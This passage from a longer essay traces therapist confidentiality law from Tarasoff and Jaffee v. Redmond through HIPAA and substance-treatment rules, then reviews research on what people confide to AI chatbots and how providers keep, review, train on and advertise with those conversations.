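Moore consulted two colleagues, decided that Poddar should be held for observation, and asked the campus police to help. Officers picked Poddar up, thought him rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter and ordered that all copies and Moore's therapy notes be destroyed and that nobody take further steps to detain Poddar. No one told Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with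 him near her home. On October 27, shortly after she returned, Poddar killed her.

That is her parents' account, which the judges had to take as true to decide whether it could support a lawsuit. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), Justice Mathew Tobriner of the Supreme Court of California, who had also written the Lifschutz opinion, concluded that it could. People ordinarily have no legal duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn others about it. Courts make an exception for those in a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim, and Tobriner held that treating the dangerous person was enough. He cited cases in which courts had held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

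Under the resulting rule, a therapist must use reasonable care to protect someone if the therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person. People usually call this a duty to warn, but reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists cannot predict violence and tend to predict it far too often. Tobriner answered that the law required only ordinary professional skill, and that Poddar's therapists had predicted correctly. He called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". To the objection that therapy depends on secrecy, he replied that California's legislature had already made an exception to the privilege for dangerous patients,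 and wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". He added that a therapist should disclose no more than the danger required, and do it discreetly.

As public employees, the therapists were immune from suit for failing to confine Poddar, so Tarasoff's parents could sue them only for failing to warn. The police owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. This result is uncomfortable because the officers had held Poddar and let him go, while Moore had tried to have him detained. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

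Justice Stanley Mosk agreed only because the therapists had foreseen the killing. He wrote that holding therapists liable for what they should have foreseen would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Justice William Clark dissented. He argued that confidentiality persuades people to seek treatment, to speak fully, and to trust the therapist enough to get better. Because many patients voice threats and very few carry them out, he reasoned, a therapist afraid of a lawsuit would warn too often or have too many patients committed. He cited an estimate that hospitals already confined as many as twenty harmless people for each one who would turn violent, and he predicted a net increase in violence.

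### States that say "must" and states that say "may"

The decision was binding only in California. *Tarasoff in Missouri* (Boulos, Mallela and Felthous, 2023) describes how courts elsewhere adopted their own versions, some finding a duty to warn and others a broader duty to protect. Therapists could be liable whether or not they gave a warning, and one psychiatrist who did was held liable for breaching confidentiality. Mental health professionals lobbied for clearer rules, and 37 states had statutes by the time of the review *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*. These statutes differ on whether the danger must be imminent or only serious, whether there must be a specific threat or only an identifiable victim, and whether the therapist is required or only allowed to act.

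The economist Griffin Edwards counted 33 states that imposed a duty to warn, through statutes or court decisions, and 11 that only permitted a disclosure. According to *The Tarasoff Rule*, the remaining six had neither a statute nor a court decision on the question: Arkansas, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Mexico and North Dakota. But a 2002 review by Paul Herbert and a colleague had counted only 27 states that imposed a duty and 13 that gave no guidance. If specialists cannot agree on which states require a warning, a therapist who must decide quickly about a dangerous patient is unlikely to do better. The psychiatrists' own code, which *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* describes as coming down "squarely on the fence", says that they "may find it necessary" to reveal confidences when danger is imminent.

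### Jaffee v. Redmond

Tarasoff concerned what therapists may or must say outside court. Twenty years later, a case that began with a police shooting settled whether a federal court could make them testify.

On June 27, 1991, Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in an Illinois suburb, answered a call about a fight and shot and killed Ricky Allen. She said he was about to stab a man he was chasing, but his relatives said he was unarmed, and his estate sued her. The estate's lawyers learned that Redmond had attended about fifty counseling sessions since the shooting with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker, and they asked for Beyer's notes. The trial judge ordered Redmond and Beyer to produce them. When they refused, he told the jurors they could presume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case. The jury awarded the estate $545,000.

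The verdict was overturned on appeal. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court recognized, by a vote of 7 to 2, a federal privilege for confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient in the course of diagnosis or treatment. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a physician can often treat a physical illness by examining the patient, but a therapist depends on what the patient is willing to say, and the mere possibility of disclosure may keep the patient from speaking. He added that society also benefits when people recover, and that all fifty states already had some form of the privilege, which would give patients little protection if federal courts could ignore it.

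Stevens also thought that courts would lose little evidence to the privilege. Without it, patients would know that their words could reach a courtroom and would not make the damaging admissions that opposing lawyers hope to find.

The appeals court had also favored a privilege, but one that would give way whenever a judge thought the need for the evidence outweighed the patient's privacy. The Supreme Court rejected this balancing test because a patient has to decide what to say during the session, when nobody can know how a judge will weigh the matter years later. Stevens wrote, quoting an earlier case, that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". The Colorado judges who protected the Tattered Cover's sales records accepted case-by-case balancing, which leaves book buyers with the same uncertainty.

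Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent makes a better case against the privilege than its reputation as a joke about mothers suggests. He noted that for most of history people took their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, and no court gave any of them a privilege. He asked why therapy had become a thriving business before the privilege existed if patients would not speak without it: "Were the patients paying money to lie to their analysts all those years?" He also argued that the privilege harms someone, usually an individual who cannot prove a valid claim or, worse, a valid defense. He objected more strongly to including social workers, whose training varied widely, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined him on that point.

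Scalia was right that the majority had little evidence of how many patients would be deterred without a privilege. His argument that psychotherapy thrived before the privilege existed is weaker, since patients may have talked freely only because they wrongly assumed that nobody could make their therapists repeat what they said. The majority limited the privilege to licensed professionals, which excludes bartenders and appears to exclude AI assistants.

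### Footnote 19 and the dangerous patient

Stevens wrote in a footnote that the privilege must sometimes give way, for example if only a therapist's disclosure can avert a serious threat of harm. Lower courts have disagreed ever since about whether he meant only that the therapist may warn the victim or that prosecutors may also call the therapist as a witness.

In 1999, Steven Chase, an Oregon man with bipolar disorder, showed his psychiatrist a day planner that listed people he had thought of killing, including two FBI agents. She eventually told the police and the FBI, and at his trial she testified about what he had said. In *United States v. Chase* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that she had been right to break confidentiality to warn them, but that the privilege should have kept her from testifying. Chase's conviction stood because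 the jury had acquitted him of the threats he made in therapy and convicted him of one he made to a clinic's telephone operator.

The judges gave four reasons for keeping the two protections apart:

- Almost every state lets therapists warn but does not let them testify, and a looser federal rule would weaken those states' promises to patients.
- A warning protects someone now, while testimony proves a past act, often after the danger has gone.
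- The experts who drafted a federal therapy privilege in 1972 left out a dangerous-patient exception.
- A patient can forgive a disclosure meant to protect somebody much more easily than one meant to put the patient in prison.

The Sixth Circuit had already reached the same result in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Roy Lee Hayes, Defendant-appellee* (2000). The Tenth Circuit had taken the opposite view in 1998, in the case of a patient who had talked of shooting President Clinton. It would admit the therapist's testimony if the threat was serious and disclosure was the only way to avert harm. The Fifth Circuit avoided the question in *USA v. Auster* (2008) by holding that a patient who knew his threat would be passed on had not spoken in confidence. According to the digest *Physician Testimony on a Patient's Possession of Cyanide Admitted Erroneously* (2014), the trial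 judge in *United States of America v. Hessam Ghane* (2012) wrongly used a dangerous-patient exception to admit a psychiatrist's testimony about a suicidal chemist who kept potassium cyanide in his apartment, but the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction.

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, in *Privilege in the Federal Courts* (2008), thought the wording favored the exception, since a privilege can only "give way" in a courtroom. He also granted that some dangerous people cannot be committed to a hospital, so convicting them may be the only way to protect their victims. But he worried about California, where judges had come to treat a threat as ending the privilege for all purposes. Therapists there had testified to prove premeditation and at death penalty hearings, and prosecutors had charged patients who were already in the hospital and had never tried to hurt anyone. Appelbaum preferred to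 have no exception unless courts could hold it to its original purpose. This seems the sounder view, given how far California's judges had gone.

England and Canada allow therapists to disclose that a patient is dangerous, but have not firmly established an American-style duty to warn. In *W v Egdell* (1989), lawyers for a man detained after killing five people hired a psychiatrist, Henry Egdell, to support his bid for release. Egdell found him still dangerous and fascinated by explosives, and the lawyers dropped the application. Egdell sent his report to the hospital anyway. The Court of Appeal held that he owed the patient confidentiality but that the public interest justified telling the responsible authorities.

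In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man charged with sexually assaulting a prostitute told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he planned to kill prostitutes in a particular district of Vancouver. Canada's Supreme Court set aside the privilege between lawyer and client, which is stronger than any privilege therapists have. It told judges to consider whether an identifiable person or group faced a clear risk, whether the risk was of death or serious injury, and whether it was imminent. Many American statutes require an identifiable victim, so they would have poorly fitted a threat against a group of people in one district.

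### Does confidentiality make people talk?

Clark, Stevens and Scalia all argued about facts that researchers can study. Carol Ford and colleagues tested part of the question in 1997 with 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student listened to one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor, assigned at random. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in the first, promised it with stated exceptions in the second, and did not mention it in the third.

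A promise of confidentiality, whether complete or qualified by exceptions, raised the share of students willing to disclose sensitive matters, such as sex, drug use and mental health, from 39 to 46.5 percent. The share willing to return to the doctor rose from 53 to 67 percent. Fewer students would return after the qualified promise (62 percent) than after the complete one (72 percent).

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the promise caused the difference. But the students heard a recording of a physician and reported only what they would do. More than half said they would hold something back even after a promise. The study supports Stevens's view that assurances matter, but it is also consistent with Scalia's point that many people talk without them. It did not test the effect of a privilege, which most teenagers have presumably never heard of.

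Edwards tested Clark's prediction in 2014. States adopted their rules at different times, so he could compare changes in homicide rates in states that had adopted a mandatory duty with changes in states that had not, while allowing for lasting differences between states. He estimated that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5 percent. The laws may have led patients with violent thoughts to avoid therapy or keep quiet in it, and therapists to avoid such patients.

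The estimate is weak evidence on its own. Edwards had no records of who skipped therapy or what therapists did, so the mechanism is a guess. Homicide rates also changed sharply in these decades for reasons such as the drug trade, which affected some states more than others. His results depend on which states count as mandatory, and other reviewers classify them differently. Five percent of all homicides is also a very large effect for a rule that affects only people in therapy or considering it. Still, the study makes it harder to assume that a duty to warn saves lives on balance, as the Tarasoff majority largely did.

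### What HIPAA requires

Since April 2003, most therapists have also had to follow the privacy rule issued under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The rule applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process claims, and health care providers who send certain transactions electronically, mainly bills to insurers. It also covers contractors that handle records for them. A therapist who takes only cash and never bills electronically can fall outside the rule but must still follow state law. State law prevails over the rule where it is stricter.

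The rule gives special protection to "psychotherapy notes", which are a therapist's notes on the contents of a counseling session, kept separate from the rest of the medical record. They do not include the diagnosis, medication, session times, treatment plan or summaries of progress. The therapist needs the patient's specific written authorization for most disclosures of the notes, even to another clinician. If a therapist types everything into the main chart, none of it legally counts as psychotherapy notes, and the patient has only the ordinary protection.

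A therapist may release ordinary records in response to a court order, but only what the order authorizes. If a lawyer sends a subpoena without a court order, the therapist needs assurance that the lawyer has made reasonable efforts either to notify the patient, with time to object, or to get a protective order limiting use of the records. Police can get records with a warrant, a court order, a grand jury subpoena, or a written administrative demand that is relevant and specific. Without any of these, they can still ask for a few identifying details, such as name, date of birth and blood type, to find a suspect or a missing person.

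A therapist may also disclose information to someone who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat. According to *Mental Health Practitioners*, a guide from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, this permission extends to psychotherapy notes when the therapist acts in good faith. HIPAA doesn't require anyone to warn, so any such duty comes from the states. Another provision lets a therapist report a patient's admission of a past violent crime to help police catch the patient, but it doesn't apply if the patient made the admission while in treatment for the tendency behind the crime.

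### Stricter rules for drinking and drugs

If the woman who told ChatGPT about her drinking had gone to an alcohol clinic, a separate set of federal rules, known as Part 2 (42 CFR Part 2), would probably have covered her. They apply to substance use treatment programs that receive federal assistance, which most do in some form. Congress passed the underlying laws in the early 1970s because people were avoiding treatment for fear of arrest.

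Under Part 2, obtaining a patient's records without her consent requires a special court order as well as a subpoena, because the order permits the clinic to disclose them but does not compel it to. If the police want to use the records against her, the judge must find that the crime is extremely serious, that the records are likely to be of substantial value, that no other method would work, and that the public interest outweighs the harm to her and to the clinic. Part 2 has exceptions for medical emergencies, reports of child abuse and crimes at the clinic, but no general one for warning a potential victim.

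A 2024 revision made it easier to share these records for treatment and billing by letting patients consent once to all future uses of that kind. It still required consent or a court order before anyone could use the records against the patient, and it made explicit that this applies to civil cases. In a custody case, her husband's lawyer would therefore find it much harder to use the clinic's file than her chat history, even if both contained the same sentence.

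### When the subpoena arrives

If she had confided in an ordinary therapist instead, the lawyer might subpoena the therapist. A careful therapist would neither ignore the subpoena nor hand over the file. The therapist also should not confirm to the lawyer that she is a patient, because that fact is confidential too.

A therapist who receives a subpoena checks, usually with a lawyer or malpractice insurer, who issued it, whether it is valid in that state, what it covers and when the response is due. The therapist then calls the patient or her lawyer. The privilege belongs to the patient, so she decides whether to waive it, and she should know that agreeing to release one helpful letter may allow much more to be disclosed. If she consents in writing, the therapist sends only what she has authorized.

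If the patient objects or can't be reached, the therapist claims the privilege on her behalf, which California law requires. Her lawyer or the therapist's asks the court to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The party claiming the privilege generally has to show that it applies. The judge may read the records privately before ruling, and may decide that her fitness as a parent has put some of her treatment at issue. If the judge orders disclosure, the therapist produces what the order names, withholds any separate psychotherapy notes unless the order covers them, and asks for limits on who may see the records. A therapist who still refuses may be jailed for contempt, as Lifschutz was.

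Under these rules, the other side's lawyer may still obtain a patient's records, but has to go through someone with a professional duty to the patient, and the patient usually hears about the demand in time to fight it.

### Counseling as a business

Companies can offer much the same help with far fewer of these obligations. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, connects people in distress with trained volunteers by text message. In 2018 it helped set up Loris, a for-profit company that sold software to make customer service agents more empathetic. The charity held a stake in Loris and gave it data from the text conversations.

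Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that users had agreed to its linked terms. Neither defense is very convincing, because de-identified conversations can still be recognizable and a person texting about suicide is in no state to study terms of service. Within days the charity stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had.

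Unlike Crisis Text Line, BetterHelp sells sessions with licensed therapists. It had customers fill in a questionnaire on topics such as depression, medication and thoughts of suicide before matching them with a therapist, and it promised to keep their health information private. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused BetterHelp of giving customers' email addresses and other data to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. According to the complaint, BetterHelp also used the fact that people had previously been in therapy to help Facebook find similar people to target.

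BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, mostly for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It said its practices were standard in the industry and that it had not shared what people told their therapists. Even if that is true, an email address on a list of therapy customers discloses that its owner sought therapy. Lifschutz had gone to jail rather than confirm that about a single patient. The agency acted under its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, not under HIPAA. Its final order, in July 2023, banned BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and required it to tell the companies that had received the data to delete it.

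## What people tell AI assistants and what they expect, 2022 to 2026

Outsiders have rarely seen what people write to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Estimates of how often people confide in it range from about 2 percent of messages to a third of users. Much of that gap comes from differences in what researchers count, and some from differences in whose conversations they can get.

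### The WildChat conversations

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Its creators offered free use of the models, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to let their conversations be collected and shared. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, taking only one from each IP address so that heavy users would not dominate. They used commercial software to detect identifying details such as names and email addresses. They also had GPT-4 label sensitive topics and checked some of its labels by hand.

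More than 70 percent of the conversations contained something the software flagged as identifying, although WildChat's creators had already tried to remove such details. This is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the detections were names of people and organizations, many of them in stories, where nobody can tell whether a character is real. More telling, almost 15 percent of the conversations touched on a sensitive topic that this kind of software isn't built to notice, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. Another wrote of feeling lonely while their parents divorced.

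People also disclosed information about others. About half of the translation requests contained identifying details, and users who wanted help with a reply often pasted in private emails and text messages word for word, without the senders' consent.

The sample could overstate or understate how much sensitive material people share with AI assistants. Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that people may have chosen WildChat to hide activity they did not want linked to their own accounts, which would exaggerate the amount. But people who took the sharing agreement seriously may have kept their worst troubles out of their chats.

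### OpenAI's own counts

OpenAI can draw on far more conversations than any outside researcher. In September 2025 it published *How People Use ChatGPT*, written with economists from Harvard and Duke, which used a language model to sort users' messages by topic. Only 1.9 percent concerned relationships and personal reflection. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* cites this figure to argue that the idea of AI becoming people's therapist is a myth.

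The figure doesn't support that conclusion. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9 percent is 47.5 million messages. The classifier also sorts messages mainly by the kind of help a user wants, so a request to polish a letter to an estranged husband may count as writing, and a question about drinking may count as health advice. The figure is also a share of messages, so it doesn't show what share of users send such messages. A man who writes about his marriage in four of the 200 messages he sends each month has told OpenAI about it, even though those four are only 2 percent of his messages.

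OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published a month later, estimates that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The weekly estimates are 0.07 percent for possible psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent for unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups.

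ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent came to 1.2 million people, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates. By September 2026 it had more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the rate has not changed, the calculation is now:

1,000,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500,000 people a week.

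OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate, so the estimate of 1.5 million people a week is only an illustration. Small detection errors could also change it considerably. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and a system that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce a million false alarms among a billion users. It would also miss people who hide what they intend. Even if the true number were a tenth of the estimate, 150,000 people a week would be leaving written evidence of suicidal thinking on a company's servers.

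The newest usage data, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), run to September 2026 and cover only personal accounts. Rijo (2026) examined all 24 of the underlying files, which classify a million messages a month, in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 48.4 percent in July 2024 to 67.8 percent. Practical guidance, which includes health and fitness, tutoring and how-to advice, is now the largest category, at 28.1 percent. These categories are too broad to show how many of the messages are intimate.

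OpenAI's published data exclude minors, people who have deleted their accounts, and people who have opted out of having their conversations used for training. Those who opt out presumably care more than most about privacy. They may confide less than other users, or may have opted out because they confide more, but the data do not show which.

### Histories donated by users

In February 2026 researchers at Rutgers University paid more than a thousand people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to export and donate their entire ChatGPT histories. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used a language model to check all 1.24 million messages and found personal information in 34.5 percent of them.

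Many of the personal details were mundane. Work and education accounted for a quarter of the flagged messages, and habits and lifestyle for almost a fifth. A little under a quarter of the flagged messages, or about 8 percent of all messages, fell into the categories closest to what a therapist hears: mood and personality, family and relationships, physical health, mental health, and sex and dating. Users kept disclosing personal details throughout their histories, and only slightly more than half of the flagged messages came in the first half.

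Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found health information in about 21 percent of 179,057 conversations from the same donors. Zaman and Garimella's two health categories cover less than 2 percent of messages. The results are compatible, because conversations averaged about six user messages and one disclosure was enough for a conversation to count. Zaman and Hoque also used a much wider definition of health information, which included diet, exercise, and a person's age if given alongside a health question. Only about 3,100 conversations, or 1.7 percent, mainly concerned stigmatized conditions, such as addiction, mental illness and sexually transmitted infections. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found health information in 11.7 percent of single conversation turns and details of family or friends in 12.8 percent. It also found that people disclosed more when they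 treated ChatGPT as a companion.

Donated histories include conversations from long before anyone asked for them, so the study could not have influenced what people typed in those conversations. But someone whose history describes an affair or a crime can decline to donate, or delete that conversation before exporting the rest. Two-thirds of the donors whose histories were long enough to analyze were men, and more than three-quarters were under 35.

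Zaman and Garimella also removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, and tested how well a language model could guess personal details from the rest. It guessed the right country for about four in five users, which was easier for Brazilians because many wrote in Portuguese. It got about three-quarters of genders right, though guessing "male" every time would have got two-thirds, and it did not get the right age group for any user over 45. Guessing a person's country falls far short of identifying them. Still, deleting the name from a long conversation leaves more personal information behind than when a librarian deletes the link between reader and book, which removes nearly everything personal in the record.

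### How many people say they confide

Surveys count people instead of messages and produce much higher figures. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* found that 24 percent of the American adults it surveyed used language models for their mental health. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Almost half of the users in severe psychological distress had done so.

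People seek support from AI for problems that any therapist would recognize. In Sentio's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support*, the most common reasons were anxiety (79.8 percent) and depression (72.4 percent). About two-fifths of respondents mentioned relationships and a third mentioned trauma.

A survey can include people who opted out of training or deleted their history, whom OpenAI's data omit. But its results depend on respondents' memory and candor, and "used for mental health" can mean one question about insomnia or a nightly conversation about suicide. Opinions are a poor guide to behavior here. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help, yet large numbers use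 them this way.

### What users think happens to their words

Some users assume that the law protects a conversation with a chatbot as it protects one with a therapist. Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans for a 2025 paper on using general-purpose chatbots for mental health, and some believed that HIPAA or similar rules covered what they typed. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot's apparent empathy, which people took as a sign that somebody was accountable for it, as a therapist would be. HIPAA does not normally cover a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public.

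Users can also be wrong about storage. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users for a 2024 paper and found that mistaken ideas about how the systems worked kept people from seeing the risks. ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves facts about a user for later conversations, makes such mistakes easy. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 saved memories and found that fewer than 5 percent immediately followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember something. One memory, which they altered to protect the user, recorded outpatient treatment for opioid addiction.

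Zaman and Hoque treat this as evidence that users have lost control, but they did not ask the donors what they expected. Some donors may have left the feature on because they liked it. Interviewers do ask people what they expect, but a few dozen interviews can establish only that a belief exists, not how common it is. Estimating that would require a large representative survey with separate questions about storage, human review and the law, since a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

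Human review is probably the hardest of the three to keep in mind, because nothing on the screen suggests that a person might read the conversation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team whose job is to read disturbing messages. One member, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

Some users who think about privacy still share sensitive information with AI assistants. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study, said, "I don't really tell people my disability; I tell AI my disability." Another participant, who has hearing loss, had never mentioned it to an assistant, partly from concern about giving identifying information and partly because they typed their questions, so their hearing made no difference. A log of their conversations would look the same whichever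 reason led them to leave it out.

### Do people tell a machine more than a person?

The best-known experiment, by Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014), predates ChatGPT by eight years. Participants had a health screening interview with an animated character on a screen. The researchers led some to believe that a computer ran the character, and others that a human operator controlled it. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported being less afraid to disclose and trying less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

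People spoke more freely when they thought no human was listening. This belief probably caused the difference, because the researchers varied what people believed about the interviewer. AI providers' staff sometimes read conversations, so the result suggests that some users would say less if they kept this in mind. But the effect may be smaller for AI assistants, because an operator who listens live is more inhibiting than a small chance that a stranger will read the transcript later.

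In later experiments, machines had less of an advantage. Annabell Ho and colleagues (2018) had participants chat with a partner they believed was either a person or a chatbot. A human wrote all the replies. Participants benefited about as much from disclosing their feelings in both cases. Mireshghallah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Emmelyn Croes and colleagues as finding that people can disclose as much to chatbots as to other people, probably because chatbots seem anonymous and do not judge. A student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had told ChatGPT "insecurities and fears" that would be hard to share even with a close friend.

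### Warnings and promises

There is less evidence on whether a privacy notice changes what people type. All WildChat users had accepted an agreement about the sharing of their conversations, and some still described their drug use. A notice therefore does not deter everyone, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many people it deterred. In the study of privacy tools, two students mentioned the danger of confiding too much when interviewed before trying the tools, and no participant mentioned it afterward, but with so few people that difference could easily be chance.

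In *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy*, Chelsea Lubbe and Ray Epstein (2025) argue that survivors of sexual assault may avoid assistants if they learn that their conversations can end up in court. A survivor might ask ChatGPT whether what happened to her counts as assault, and a defense lawyer could later use the question to suggest that she was never sure. The fear is reasonable, but Lubbe and Epstein offer it as a prediction, without data on what survivors have done. Conversation logs would be poor evidence for testing it because they don't include questions that people decided not to ask.

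A promise of confidentiality could lead people to disclose more, and clinical researchers have tested this for doctors, most directly in the 1997 trial with California high school students. No one appears to have run an equivalent trial for AI assistants, which would randomly vary what the assistant promised and compare what users typed. A promise might also make people disclose less. Eleanor Singer and colleagues found in 1992 that elaborate assurances of confidentiality could make people less willing to answer a survey, apparently because the assurances led them to expect intrusive questions. A trial on real conversations would need a provider's cooperation, and the provider would have to keep whatever promise it made.

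## What providers keep, read and train on, 2022 to 2026

No general federal privacy law governs how long American providers may keep a conversation or whether they may train on it. Each company writes its own rules for personal accounts. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, several have loosened those rules as they looked for training data and advertising income.

### Six sets of consumer rules

The table below compares the rules for personal accounts, and some entries are older than others. Anthropic's retention periods come from its *How long do you store my data?*. Microsoft's are for its Copilot assistant before August 18, 2026, when a new version of the app arrived with its own privacy articles. The Grok row relies on answers that xAI (2025) published for users in May 2025. The company, now called SpaceXSI, has since revised its privacy policy, most recently in October 2026, according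 to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Meta's row, except for advertising, comes from King, Klyman and colleagues' 2025 audit, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. A dash means "not specified".

| Provider | Kept by default | After deletion | Temporary chats | Training | Human review | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes | Up to 30 days, longer for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days, no training | On unless the user opts out | Abuse, support and legal matters; model improvement unless the user opts out | Ads on Free and Go plans, based on the current chat and, if personalized, on past chats |
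| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes; training copies up to 5 years | Up to 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years | No training | On unless the user turns it off | Flagged chats and feedback; training staff if training is on | None |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months | Reviewed chats up to 3 years | 72 hours, no training | On unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | A subset for quality; some for safety regardless of settings | Chats not used for ads |
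| Meta (Meta AI) | No fixed limit | – | – | On, with no clear way to opt out | Contractors have read chats | Chats used to target ads |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | 18 months | – | – | On unless the user opts out | Some chats, for safety and quality | Personalized ads unless the user opts out |
| xAI (Grok) | Until the user deletes | Up to 30 days, longer for safety or legal reasons | Up to 30 days, no training | On unless the user opts out | Model improvement, security and legal matters | No sharing of data for advertising |

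The 30-day periods have large exceptions. If Anthropic's software flags a chat as breaking the usage policy, the company may keep the text for two years and the software's scores for seven. For the last five of those years, Anthropic could hold the scores without the text needed to check them. Giving feedback can also prolong storage. If a Gemini user has turned off Keep activity but complains about an answer, the complaint includes the last 24 hours of chats, which Google can keep for three years, disconnected from the account. A court can override all these periods, as one did for ChatGPT in 2025.

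Opting out of training does not end human review. Google's reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons, and Microsoft's users cannot opt out of its safety review, according to DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services. OpenAI's temporary chats can use ChatGPT's existing memory of the user unless she turns this off at the start, and they become ordinary chats if she saves them. In some regions, though not in the European Union or Britain, people who used Grok without logging in could not opt out of training.

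### How the defaults changed

OpenAI trained on consumer conversations from the beginning. In April 2023, weeks after Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there, the company let users switch off their chat history, which also stopped training on new chats. It later separated the two settings, so people could keep their history and still opt out of training.

Anthropic, by contrast, at first trained on Claude chats only if users had explicitly agreed, apart from chats flagged for safety or sent in as feedback. It changed this policy in August 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic may now train on chats unless the user disables the setting. Existing users got a pop-up with the training switch already on. They had until October 8 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue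 using Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic also extended retention to five years for users who allowed training, compared with the 30 days that otherwise applied after deletion. The change covered only new or resumed chats, so adding one line to a conversation from 2024 would bring it under the new rule. Requiring users to choose is better than changing a default without telling them, but a preset switch in a pop-up is a weak form of consent when the user opened Claude to do something else.

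In October 2025 Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's exchanges with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads it showed them on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chatted about hiking might see ads for boots. Users could adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to keep their chats out of the system was not to use Meta AI. Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, but divorce was not among them. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

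OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. Its system picks an ad partly from the subject and apparent intent of the current conversation. If personalization is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, so its software must first recognize those conversations. Users can avoid ads by paying more or by accepting fewer free messages.

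A click can still tell an advertiser something about a conversation, because advertisers can give OpenAI hints about the conversations in which an ad belongs. A law firm that aimed its ad at people discussing separation, for example, could guess why a visitor had come without seeing the chat. Advertisers may also send OpenAI data about what people bought, under a policy revised in April 2026, as PPC Land reported.

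Anthropic used the occasion to advertise Claude with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy*, 2026). Google does not currently use Gemini chats for ads either, and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. Neither position binds the company the way a statute binds a New York library. Anthropic has already replaced an earlier rule on training that was just as clear.

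### What the Stanford audit found

King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy documents of six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened new accounts and collected whatever the sign-up pages, chat window and settings linked to, which brought the total to 28 documents. They sorted the provisions by hand, using categories taken mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

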